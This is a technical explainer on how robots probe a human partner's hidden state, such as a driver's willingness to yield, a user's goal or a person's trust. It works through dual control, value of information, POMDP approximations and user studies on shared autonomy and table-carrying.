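# How robots probe a human partner's hidden state: dual control and the value of information

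## The decision problem: when is it worth testing a person?

Robots that work or drive near people have to act on facts they cannot observe. A car joining a motorway cannot sense whether the driver alongside will make room, and a robot arm helping someone at a table cannot see which cup the person means to pick up. Researchers in human-robot interaction call such a fact a hidden state. It can be a goal, a driving style, a willingness to adapt, or anything else unobservable about the person that shapes their behaviour. The robot can still learn about it from how the person reacts. If the car edges towards the lane line, an accommodating driver tends to ease off and a stubborn one tends to hold speed. A robot is probing when it chooses an action partly because the person's reaction will reveal the hidden state.

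Probing takes time, may alarm the other driver, and gains nothing if the car would merge behind the driver however they responded. Two bodies of theory from the 1960s address this tradeoff: dual control, from control engineering, and the value of information, from decision analysis. Together they give an exact rule for when a test is worth doing. Hardly anyone can apply the rule exactly, because the calculation becomes unmanageable with even a slightly realistic model of the person. Working robots therefore use approximations, which go wrong in different ways.

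### A merge, a belief and a response model

A merging car gives an example small enough to work through by hand, using invented penalties. The driver in the next lane either yields to merging cars or does not. Merging behind has a penalty of 10 for either type of driver, mostly for lost time. Merging ahead has a penalty of 2 if the driver yields and 30 if not, since the car must then brake hard and back out. The car can also nudge towards the lane, with a penalty of 1, and watch what the driver does, or wait, with a penalty of 0.5, and learn nothing.

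The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the possible hidden states. With only two types of driver, the belief is a single number b, the probability that this driver yields, which starts at 0.6. To learn from a nudge, the car also needs a response model, which predicts how a person with a given hidden state would react to each robot action. Here the model predicts that a yielding driver slows down after a nudge 90% of the time and a non-yielding driver 10%.

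Bayes' rule combines the two. For each possible hidden state θ,

b′(θ) = P(response | θ, action) × b(θ) / P(response | action)

where b′ is the belief after the response. If the driver slows, the new probability of a yielding driver is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. If the driver holds speed, it is 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. The denominators matter too. Before it nudges, the car can already work out that it has a 58% chance of seeing the driver slow, and so a 58% chance of ending up with a belief of 0.93. Any calculation of what a test is worth rests on this forecast of the robot's own future belief. Where the response probabilities are the same for every type, the fraction leaves b unchanged, and the action teaches nothing. Waiting is an action of that sort.

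Working planners use richer response models. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses the "noisily rational" or Boltzmann model, which robotics borrowed from cognitive science. It assumes that people usually do what serves them best, and that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its usefulness to the person. The hidden state then determines what the person finds useful. In one of the paper's driving examples, it consists of how distracted the driver is, on a continuous scale, and which lane the driver prefers. In another, it consists of how cooperative the person is and what the person assumes about the robot, from expecting the best of it to ignoring it altogether. Hidden states can also drift, as when a driver's attention wanders, so Hu and Fisac spread the belief out a little after each application of Bayes' rule.

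The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the model from operations research to artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of states, actions, observations, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation given the action and the state it led to. When a person is part of the problem, the robot can observe positions and speeds directly, and only the facts about the person are hidden. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly updated belief contains everything useful about the past, so also keeping a record of old actions and observations would not raise the expected reward. A planner can therefore treat the belief as a state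 and plan over it.

The model also has no separate class of information-gathering actions. Stopping to ask for directions delays a robot, and a robot that drives on may learn from a collision that the corridor is a dead end. Every action changes the world and most also provide information, so the optimal plan has to account for both effects.

### How the worth of learning enters the plan

Working backwards from the end of the task gives the Bellman recursion, the basic equation of sequential planning. For a robot with a person nearby, Hu and Fisac write it in essentially this form:

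Vₖ(x, b) = minᵤ { ℓ(x, u) + E[ Vₖ₊₁(x′, b′) ] }

Here x is the physical state, b the belief, u the robot's action and ℓ the cost of the current step. Vₖ is the lowest expected cost from step k to the end of the task. The expectation E averages over the hidden state (with probabilities from b), the person's response and outside disturbances. The response produces a new physical state x′ and, through Bayes' rule, a new belief b′.

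Learning matters in the equation only because the future cost depends on b′ and u affects how far b′ is likely to move. The equation includes no separate reward for information, so, as Hu and Fisac point out, the optimal robot probes only as far as probing improves its expected performance on the task.

If the car in the merge example has to choose at once, merging ahead costs 2b + 30(1 − b), or 30 − 28b, and merging behind costs 10. The lowest available cost is therefore 10 until b reaches 20/28, about 0.714, and then falls in a straight line to 2 at b = 1. A nudge changes the belief from 0.6 to either 0.93 or 0.14. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is still 0.6, because the car cannot expect the evidence to push its belief in a particular direction. The average cost, however, falls from 10 to 0.58 × 3.93 + 0.42 × 10, or 6.48. The difference of 3.52 is the value of information,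 which is the amount by which the expected cost of the task falls because the car can wait for an observation before deciding.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the general version. Each contingent plan has an expected value that is a straight-line function of the belief. The optimal value at each belief is given by the highest line, so its graph bends where one plan overtakes another. Some plan fits well at the edges of the graph, where beliefs are confident, but none does in the middle, where they are uncertain. An observation helps when the beliefs it might produce fall on both sides of a bend. If they all lie on one straight stretch, the same plan is best after every response and the observation has no value. A test is worth running only when it adds more value than is lost by running it.

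### Why nobody solves the recursion exactly

A plan under uncertainty is a tree in which the robot acts, sees one of several responses, and chooses its next action based on that response. With four actions and two possible responses, there are 4 plans of one step, 64 of two steps, 16,384 of three and more than a billion of four. An algorithm can discard most of them, because most aren't the best plan under any belief, but identifying the useful ones is itself intractable, as Hauskrecht noted in a 2000 survey of approximate methods. Finding the optimal plan over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. When the number of steps is unlimited, the corresponding yes-or-no question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. Hauskrecht also tried several exact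 algorithms on a maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight observations, and none finished with an optimal or nearly optimal answer.

Those results concern problems with a small number of states. A person's attentiveness varies continuously, so the robot has to track a continuous probability distribution over it. Hu and Fisac observe that even a belief that starts as a bell curve loses that shape after one update, because human responses do not follow a bell curve. Dividing the belief space into a grid makes the problem finite again, but the computation grows exponentially. The planner must also compute nested expectations. To score an action, it averages over the person's possible responses, and to score each response, it must find the best next action, which requires averaging over responses again. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*,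 name this nesting as one of the two main reasons why planning to gather information is hard.

Most robots that move in real time avoid planning to the end of the task. Under model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first and then plans again from an updated belief. If the belief stays fixed within each plan, this falls short of the full recursion, and the robot will never choose an action in order to learn. Such a robot is a passive planner. It may still learn a good deal from what it observes, but only as a side effect of actions chosen for other reasons.

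### Dual control and its neighbours

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum started dual control theory. His *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced the idea in a comparison of communication theory and automatic control, and *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal algorithm in general form. His *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) described a controller that combines trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the system to the required state. The word "dual" refers to these two jobs, which the same input has to do.

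Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse made the notion precise in 1974. A control action has a dual effect if it changes both the physical state and future uncertainty about a hidden state. For a continuous hidden state, this means the action can alter the variance of the later estimate or a higher-order measure of its spread. When the hidden state is one of a few types, Hu and Fisac use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution. Nudging has a dual effect in the merge, while waiting does not.

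Bar-Shalom and Tse used the definition to ask when a controller can ignore the dual effect. The simplest way to do so is certainty equivalence, which means planning as if the current best estimate of the hidden state were true. For systems that respond linearly to inputs and have quadratic costs, they concluded that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect on the variance. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the proof of one direction. Certainty equivalence is optimal when the control has no dual effect, but the converse fails. Their counterexample has a sensor that gives no reading at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even ones. The input that steers best in that system is zero, which also leaves the least uncertainty, so certainty equivalence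 is optimal even though the control has a dual effect.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, looked for the exact conditions under which certainty equivalence is optimal in a very simple model. The controller picks an input u and observes θu plus noise, where θ is an unknown number. If the belief about θ has variance P, the variance afterwards is P/(1 + Pu²). If P is 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance at 1, an input of 1 halves it and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. Even in this model, the recursion generally has no closed-form solution. However, Wang and colleagues show that certainty equivalence stays optimal for a single step whenever the expected future cost does not depend on the input, even though the input still affects the uncertainty. The future costs with this property are averages,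 over the possible values of θ, of a cost that involves no later decisions adapted to what the controller learns. This is the straight-line case again. If the car had already committed to merging ahead, its expected cost would be 30 − 28b, and no information about the driver would lower it on average.

These exemptions seldom apply to robots among people. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), any link that lets an action affect later uncertainty is enough to create a dual effect, such as state-dependent or nonlinear sensing. A driver who reacts differently to different manoeuvres provides such a link, and the robot nearly always has later decisions it can adapt to what it learns.

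An early experiment gave mixed evidence on whether a planner gains much by accounting for the dual effect. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost if nothing were uncertain. The second, the caution term, covers uncertainty that the present action cannot remove but whose effect on the cost it can increase, as when a controller pushes hard on a system whose strength of response it does not know. The third, the probing term, covers uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, which the present action can reduce. They built a controller that minimises the sum and tested it on seven variants of a two-step problem with one unknown, the gain by which an input moves the system, averaging the results over 10,000 simulated runs.

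In one variant, the best prior guess of the gain was zero. Certainty equivalence and three more elaborate methods therefore applied no input, learned nothing and had an average cost of 24.10. The controller with the probing term reduced the cost to 18.70, and the best possible first input would have reduced it to 17.60. In the other six variants, the same controller did between 0.5 and 8 per cent worse than a passive planner that allowed for present uncertainty but not for future measurements. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed the passive planner's good performance to the short horizon and to what they called accidental learning, in which an input large enough to do the job also revealed the gain. Similarly, a robot benefits little from deliberately testing a person if its ordinary task already produces informative reactions.

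The variant where probing was worthwhile is an instance of what control engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. When a cautious controller's estimate of the gain is very uncertain, it applies almost no input, so the estimate stays uncertain. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) works through a one-parameter example in which planning one step ahead produces this caution and no probing. When the calculation includes the following step, the best first input shifts from zero to either a positive or a negative value. Similarly, a self-driving car whose predictions of other drivers are too uncertain for it to move towards any of them never learns which ones would make room.

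Decision analysts also worked on this problem. In 1966 Ronald Howard, writing on what he called information value theory, objected to using Claude Shannon's measure of information outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so two equally unlikely events carry the same information even if one is ruinous and the other trivial. Howard proposed to define the value of information as the expected loss of the best decision without it minus the expected loss of the best decision with it. The 3.52 for the nudge is a value of this kind.

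### One merge under different planners

With the belief at 0.6, the usual approximations recommend different actions for the same car.

| Planner | Treatment of the uncertainty | Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | takes the likelier type as fact | merges ahead | 13.2 |
| Passive planner | averages over the belief, foresees no learning | merges behind | 10 |
| QMDP | averages now, assumes certainty from the next step | waits, every time | 0.5 per step, without end |
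| Full recursion | foresees how the belief will change | nudges, then decides | 7.48 |
| Driver's type known | none to treat | ahead or behind to suit | 5.2 |

A certainty-equivalent planner assumes the driver will yield, since that is more likely than not, so it plans on a cost of 2 for merging ahead. The expected cost is actually 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 13.2. The passive planner compares 13.2 with the cost of 10 for merging behind, and merges behind.

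If the car already knew the driver's type, it would merge ahead in 60% of cases and behind in the rest, at an average cost of 5.2. Perfect knowledge would therefore reduce the expected cost by 4.8, so no test of this driver is worth more than that. The nudge achieves 3.52 of this reduction but adds a cost of 1, which brings the expected total to 7.48. After the driver has slowed once, merging ahead has an expected cost of 3.93, compared with 4.04 for nudging again and then acting optimally. The optimal policy under the full recursion is therefore to nudge once and then act, even when nudges are unlimited. This result assumes that repeated readings of the same driver are independent. That assumption favors a second nudge, because a driver who missed the first one while on the phone may well miss the second.

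QMDP is the oddest entry, and robot planners use it often because it needs little computation. The name joins Q, the symbol for an action's value, to MDP, a decision process in which nothing is hidden. The method averages over the current belief but assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next step. It scores an action by adding its immediate cost to the cost of carrying on with the driver's type known. Waiting scores 0.5 + 5.2 = 5.7, nudging 1 + 5.2 = 6.2, merging behind 10 and merging ahead 13.2. Waiting has the lowest score, so the car waits. At the next step the belief is still 0.6 and the scores are the same, so the car waits again. By the fifteenth wait the total cost is 7.5, more than the whole manoeuvre would have cost with a nudge, and the car has still not merged.

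The scores are too optimistic because QMDP treats every delay as a perfect test, and so assumes knowledge that the car will not have. Hauskrecht proves that QMDP never rates a situation as worse than it really is. Hauskrecht also notes that QMDP fails to pick investigative actions in some problems but may pick them in others. Suppose waiting carried a penalty of 1.5. QMDP would then score waiting at 6.7 and choose the nudge, only because nudging had become the delay with the smallest penalty. If the driver slowed, QMDP would nudge again, because its score for a second nudge, 3.55, is lower than its score for merging ahead, 3.93. The second nudge is not actually worth its penalty. Depending on the penalties, QMDP tests too little or too much.

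### Information gain is a different quantity

Explicit dual control adds a separate reward for information to the task objective, instead of forecasting the belief's effect on later decisions. The reward is usually for information gain, the expected fall in the belief's uncertainty, and the robot receives it whether or not the information helps the task. Palafox and colleagues identify mutual information as the most common measure in this literature. It is the entropy of the unknown before the observation minus its expected entropy afterwards. In the merge, the belief of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the expected entropy after the nudge is 0.46 bits, so the nudge gains about 0.51 bits.

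Suppose merging ahead cost 12 even with a yielding driver, perhaps because the gap is tight and the car would have to accelerate hard. Merging behind at 10 is then better against either type, so no observation of the driver could change the decision, and the value of the information is zero. The nudge still gains 0.51 bits, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, which haven't changed. A planner with a bonus above about 1.95 per bit would still choose the nudge, because the bonus would exceed the nudge's cost of 1, and then merge behind as it would have done anyway.

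Lowering the bonus does not fix this. A planner that is passive apart from the bonus does not account for any change in its own later choice. In the original merge, it compares 10 for merging behind with 11, less the bonus, for nudging and then merging behind. It therefore nudges when the bonus exceeds about 1.95 per bit, the same threshold as in the altered merge. Yet the half bit gained by nudging is worth 3.52 in the original merge and nothing in the altered one. No weight on information makes this planner run the useful test without also running the useless one.

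Implicit dual control avoids the bonus by optimising task cost alone while predicting how the belief will change, so the robot probes only where probing lowers expected cost. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) contrasts this with an earlier explicit robot planner, which kept reducing its uncertainty even where performance did not depend on it. The explicit approach survives because it is simpler to use. Hu and Fisac, who work on the implicit side and approximate the recursion with a tree of sampled scenarios, grant that explicit problems are generally easier to formulate and solve. They object that designing the probing term and tuning its weight is awkward and can make performance inconsistent. The best-known explicit planner for driving near people rewards the car for a fall in entropy.

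An information bonus can still make up for a short planning horizon. If a planner looks only a few seconds ahead but the knowledge will be useful in a minute, the task cost within the plan leaves out the benefit, and a bonus for each bit gained may capture some of it. The bonus's weight is then a guess at the information's later value, and it needs revising whenever the task costs change.

### What one step of lookahead misses

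A robot can compromise between ignoring future observations and planning over all of them by valuing each test as if it had to decide right afterward. This gives the right answer in the original merge, because one nudge is enough to settle the choice, but it can give the wrong answer when tests are weaker.

Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 and the only available test is a weaker one, such as a slight drift towards the line instead of a firm nudge. It has a cost of 0.4 and reads the driver correctly 70% of the time. Merging ahead still requires a belief above 0.714. A favourable response raises the belief only to 0.70, where merging ahead has an expected cost of 10.4, compared with 10 for merging behind. An unfavourable response lowers it to 0.30. The car would merge behind in either case, so one-step lookahead gives the test a value of zero and a net value of −0.4. The planner therefore merges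 behind without testing.

Two favourable responses raise the belief to about 0.84, at which point merging ahead costs 6.34. Suppose a car tests once, merges behind if the response is unfavourable, and otherwise tests again. It stops after the first test half the time. If the first response is favourable, the belief rises to 0.70, and the second response is favourable 58% of the time. The car then merges ahead if the second response is favourable and behind if not, so its expected cost after the first test is 0.4 + 0.58 × 6.34 + 0.42 × 10 = 8.28. The expected cost from the start is 0.4 + 0.5 × 8.28 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.54. This is 0.46 less than the cost of merging behind without testing, even though the first test alone would add 0.4 to the cost with no benefit.

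Part of that worth comes from being able to stop after the first test. If the car had to commit to both tests in advance, it would incur their full cost of 0.8 every time, and the expected cost would be 9.74, a saving of only 0.26. The remaining 0.20 comes from skipping the second test in the half of cases where an unfavourable first response makes it pointless. A planner that scores fixed sequences of actions, as simple forms of MPC do, misses this 0.20 even when its horizon includes both tests, because a fixed sequence has no branch for stopping.

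Each favourable response from the 70% test multiplies the odds that the driver will yield by 7/3. The car needs odds of at least 2.5 to 1 to merge ahead. Starting from even odds, one favourable response raises them to 2.33 to 1, which is not quite enough, and a second raises them to 5.44 to 1. If merging behind carried a penalty of 5 instead of 10, the car would need odds of about 8.3 to 1, which takes three favourable responses. A planner that looked only two tests ahead would then assign the tests no value, however small the penalty for testing.

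## Robot arms that share a task with a person: passive assistance and full POMDP planning

QMDP left the merging car waiting forever because the car learned nothing while it waited, but the same approximation works well for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The person keeps pushing the stick towards the object they want, so the robot learns their goal without planning to. A robot that carries a table with someone can't learn everything it needs this way. The person's pushing shows which way they want to turn the table, but only a disagreement shows whether they would give way.

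### An arm that helps before it knows the goal

People with limited use of their arms can operate a robot arm with a joystick, but doing so is slow. A typical arm moves in six ways (three directions and three rotations) and the joystick controls two at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. Under shared control, or shared autonomy, the robot adds its own motions to the user's commands. Most of these systems predict and then act, helping only once they are confident which object the user wants.

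In 2015 Shervin Javdani, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell proposed helping with all the likely goals at once. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, give the full derivation. The hidden state is the user's goal g, which they assume stays fixed. At each step the robot sees the physical state x and the user's command u, and then picks its own motion a. If it knew the goal, ordinary planning would give the cost of each motion:

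Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + E[ V_g(x′) ]

C_g is the cost of the current step, and V_g(x′) is the lowest expected cost of finishing from the next state. When the goal is unknown, the robot needs a single policy π that does well on average over its belief b:

V(b) = min_π Σ_g b(g) V_g^π(x)

A policy here can react to later commands, so this version gives learning its proper value. It is also intractable when positions and motions are continuous. Hindsight optimisation swaps the minimum and the average:

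V_HS(b) = Σ_g b(g) min_π V_g^π(x) = Σ_g b(g) V_g(x)

Every goal now gets its own best policy, as though the robot will learn the goal before it has to commit to anything. Substituting this into the one-step equation gives the action rule, which is to choose the motion a with the lowest Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a). This method is equivalent to QMDP. Replacing one shared policy with a separate policy for each goal makes it optimistic, because the separate policies can never do worse than the shared one.

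In practice the arm moves down the slope of that sum instead of comparing every possible motion. Javdani and colleagues assign a constant cost to each moment the hand is far from a target and a cost that shrinks as it gets close. Far from the objects, V_g therefore grows in proportion to distance, and each object pulls on the hand with a strength equal to its probability. Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. If they are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel, leaving a forward pull at 80% of full strength. If the left cup has a probability of 0.8, the forward pull is still 80%, and there is also a leftward pull of 36%. When the hand is halfway between two equally likely cups, their pulls cancel completely and the arm gives no help.

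The robot uses a noisily rational response model to form its belief about which object the user wants. It counts only the user's commands as evidence, not the arm's actual movement. Otherwise it would treat its own drift towards an object as a sign that the user wanted that object, and become steadily more certain. The model also assumes that people choose each command as if the robot were not helping. With these simplifications the robot can update its belief and its motion 50 times a second.

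### What the user studies compared

Javdani and colleagues tested the hindsight planner against a predict-then-act method whose share of the control grows with its confidence in one goal. In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics used both methods to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joystick less with the hindsight planner, but felt less in control, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (hindsight planner), although with so few people this was not significantly different from neutral.

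The second study used a harder task, lining up a fork above one of three bites of food. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22, who made five attempts with each of four methods: no assistance, predict-then-act, the hindsight planner, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. Predict-then-act gave no help for 69% of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, longer than the 18.5 seconds the hindsight planner needed for the whole alignment. By then users had already done the tedious work of turning the fork to point downwards. The hindsight planner could start turning the fork at once because every bite required it. Users speared the intended bite more often with the hindsight planner than with predict-then-act or no assistance, and ranked it above predict-then-act. Full autonomy was faster still, but one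 participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

In the third study, the robot stamped gift boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. The study recruited 28 people and analysed data from 26. Under the hindsight planner, the robot's hand never came within 8 cm of the person's. Under predict-then-act, it did so 0.44% of the time, because the robot committed to a box and stopped monitoring the person. The hindsight planner was safer but slower, taking 65.9 seconds for the whole job compared with 60.6 for predict-then-act.

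These results are good evidence that a robot should act on its whole belief instead of waiting to be sure. They provide little evidence about probing, since none of the studies included a planner that probes.

### Why a probe may add little, and when it would add more

Javdani and colleagues argue that in shared control the robot gets information about the user's goal when it needs it. When all the likely goals call for the same motion, the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. When they call for different motions, the user's commands also differ, so each command shifts the robot's belief about the goal. This works like Bar-Shalom and Tse's accidental learning, except that the person supplies the informative input. If the merging car could have learned as much by waiting as by nudging, waiting would have been the better test because its penalty was half as large.

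Deliberate probing could also frustrate users. The robot would move the hand to where the commands for different goals differ most, whether or not the user wanted to go there, and Javdani and colleagues cite earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as an oracle. In the gift-wrapping task, the robot cannot probe under their model, because its motions have no effect on the person's. Javdani's doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy* (2017), also notes that approximate POMDP solvers for continuous actions take several seconds to choose one action, which would make the arm feel unresponsive.

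The argument depends on the user giving commands steadily, but good assistance can interrupt those commands. In the feeding study, many users gave little input until the robot had brought the fork near all the bites, then steered towards the one they wanted. If a user stops giving input when the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, the robot's belief doesn't change, the pulls towards the two objects cancel, and the arm gets stuck in the same way as the car. The user can end this by pushing the joystick, so the failure is minor. It would be more serious if the partner had no joystick, or if the robot's early movements made some of the goals unreachable.

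Probing also has low value partly because of the response model. A model in which people ignore the robot cannot predict that they will object when it heads for the wrong cup. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) suggest that a robot in shared control could commit to one goal to trigger a positive or negative reaction. They add that researchers would need to find out how well people tolerate this.

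People respond to the assistance. In the grasping study, some participants fought the arm and others let it do most of the task. Javdani therefore built a predictor that learns how each user reacts to help, and tested it with 55 online participants on a grid-navigation game in which the only assistance was automatic mode switching. The average cost was 35.7 without assistance, 18.8 with the original predictor and 18.1 with the new one. The rate at which user and system cancelled each other's mode switches fell from 5.7% to 3.3%. The improvement came only from the better response model, because the robot still averaged over goals by QMDP and did not plan actions in order to learn.

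Javdani had also worked on the opposite kind of task, in which a robot may be unable to do anything useful until it has gathered information. To press a small button on a microwave, for example, it may first have to locate the microwave more precisely, perhaps by touch. For these tasks, Javdani's thesis develops methods that gather just enough information to make a decision. Javdani objects to entropy as a measure, much as Howard did. The thesis calls the two approaches "two extremes" of acting under uncertainty, and describes the shared-control method as "hoping uncertainty resolves itself over time". It proposes combining them in future work. A robot would gather information until its belief reached a region where hindsight optimisation was likely to succeed, and then switch. This would still avoid solving the full POMDP, but someone would have to work out where that region begins.

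### A partner who might change their mind

Javdani's arm treats the user's goal as fixed and correct, but people sometimes choose badly because they don't know something about the robot. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. It is better for the robot to face the door, because its sensor can then see the exit, but the person may not know this and may find the other way more convenient. A robot that always gives way will often finish the job badly, but if it never gives way, it may lose the person's trust.

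The hidden state is the person's adaptability, α, the probability that they switch to the robot's strategy after a disagreement. Nikolaidis and colleagues represent it in their bounded-memory adaptation model. At each step, the person looks back over the last k steps and identifies which strategy they mostly followed and which the robot mostly followed. If the two differ, the person adopts the robot's strategy with probability α and keeps their own with probability 1 − α. The model accounts for any other behavior with a small probability of a random action. The limited memory comes from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions.

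The robot starts by assigning equal probability to five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Turning the table the same way as the person gives the robot no information about α, since every value predicts the same response. Trying to turn it the other way uses up a step, because the table does not move when the two disagree, but the person's response is informative. If we ignore the small chance of a random action, one refusal to switch changes the five probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and lowers the average α from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. A switch at the first disagreement would have raised it to 0.75.

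In a simplified example, suppose that finishing the robot's way is worth 5 more than finishing the person's way, and that each deadlocked step subtracts 1. Insisting for another step is worthwhile as long as the average α is above 0.2. The robot insists, insists again after one refusal, and complies after the second. The longer journal version, *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), reports a similar pattern in a simulated run, where the robot gives way after two steps to a partner who never adapts.

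In this small example, a passive planner would behave identically. It would insist because the person might give way now, update its belief when they refused, and stop when they seemed too unlikely to give way. Insisting also tests the person's adaptability, but here the chance of persuading them is enough to justify it. Planning to learn would help if the robot could use the knowledge in a later decision, such as how to approach a second table with the same partner.

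### What the table-carrying experiments found

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the experiment online with 69 participants, who clicked buttons to rotate a simulated table and watched videos of the result. The starting position made the worse way to turn the table look closer, and they excluded from the analysis anyone who preferred the robot's way from the start. One group worked with the adaptive robot and another with a robot that never yielded. A third group used cross-training, in which the person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preferred strategy.

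With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants ended up carrying the table the better way, compared with 26% after cross-training, a statistically significant difference in a sample of 46. Everyone gave way to the fixed robot because they could not finish otherwise, but they rated it as less trustworthy than the adaptive one. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the fixed and adaptive groups. For trust and perceived performance, the adaptive robot's ratings were not worse than the cross-trained robot's by more than the margin the researchers had set.

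Cross-training is designed to follow the person's preference, so the gap between 57% and 26% mostly reflects the benefit of pushing for a better strategy at all. Measuring the benefit of planning actions to learn about the person would have required another robot for comparison, such as one that insisted on the better strategy for two steps with every participant and then gave in.

In an earlier pilot with 30 people, the robot used a memory of only one step and sometimes mistook stubbornness for adaptability. This error began when the person and robot switched strategies at the same moment, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When the person then went back to their original strategy, which the robot had followed a step earlier, the model counted this as giving way and raised its estimate of their adaptability. This happened in 23% of the samples, and a memory of three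 steps prevented it.

Two follow-up studies tested whether adaptability is a stable trait. In a hallway-crossing task with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt while carrying the table were less likely to adapt to the robot in the hallway, which supports treating α as a trait of the person. A study of repeated table-carrying with 43 people did not support the prediction that non-adaptable partners would come to trust the robot more and so become more willing to adapt.

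In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) let the robot say "Let's rotate the table clockwise" and added a second hidden quantity to the model, the person's willingness to follow spoken commands. All the participants in that condition adopted the better strategy, compared with 60% when the robot could only act, and trust in the robot was similar in both conditions. Having the robot say it thought it knew the best way did not have a similar effect, because participants doubted that it was telling the truth.

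In the table-carrying model, the table gets stuck when the partners disagree, which gives the robot a reason to give way to a stubborn person. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied the adaptability model to a joystick-controlled arm, where only the robot's motions change the physical state. A planner rewarded only for the task would then go straight to the best object and ignore the joystick, so they had to add an explicit penalty for disagreeing with the user. In a study with 51 people, the resulting robot outperformed one that simply followed the user's preference, while keeping a high level of trust. But a designer has to choose the size of the penalty, which determines how long the arm keeps going against the user's input.

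### When the robot's actions change what it is trying to learn

In the table-carrying model, α stays constant and only the person's strategy changes. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), the hidden state is the person's trust in the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7, and it can change during the task. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object themselves. The team's rewards depend on who handles each object and what happens to it.

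| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The response model, which Chen and colleagues learned from 222 online participants, has two parts. In the first, trust rises when the robot succeeds, falls when it fails, and stays about the same or drops slightly when the person takes over. In the second, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, and the chance of letting it continue follows from the expected reward. By their formula, a person who expects success 90% of the time lets the robot take the glass in 86% of cases, and a person who expects it 70% of the time does so in only 35%. For a bottle, the figures are 71% and 67%. Moving a bottle is therefore a safe way to build trust, but the robot can learn little about a person's trust from whether they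 let it take the bottle.

Chen and colleagues compared the trust planner with one that ignored trust, in experiments with 201 people online and 20 working with a real arm. The robot succeeded every time it handled an object. The planner that ignored trust started with the glass, which carried the highest reward, and people often stopped it. The trust planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people took over the can 54% less often and the glass 31% less often with the trust planner than with the other. With the real arm, they never took over the can and took over the glass 71% less often. The trust planner earned significantly higher total reward in both settings.

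Average reported trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two planners. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to a primacy effect, in which an early success raises trust more than a late one, so the few people who let the robot take the glass first came to trust it much more. The benefit came from the order in which the robot took the objects, so a robot that always took the bottles first would probably have captured most of it without estimating anyone's trust.

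Probing appears in a second version of the task, which Chen and colleagues ran only in simulation. The robot drops the glass 90% of the time, so it is best for the person to take over. The robot can also fail on purpose, and success with a bottle is worth only 0.3. Under the computed policy, the robot first reaches for the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot moves on to the glass. If the person lets it continue, trust is probably too high, so the robot deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass.

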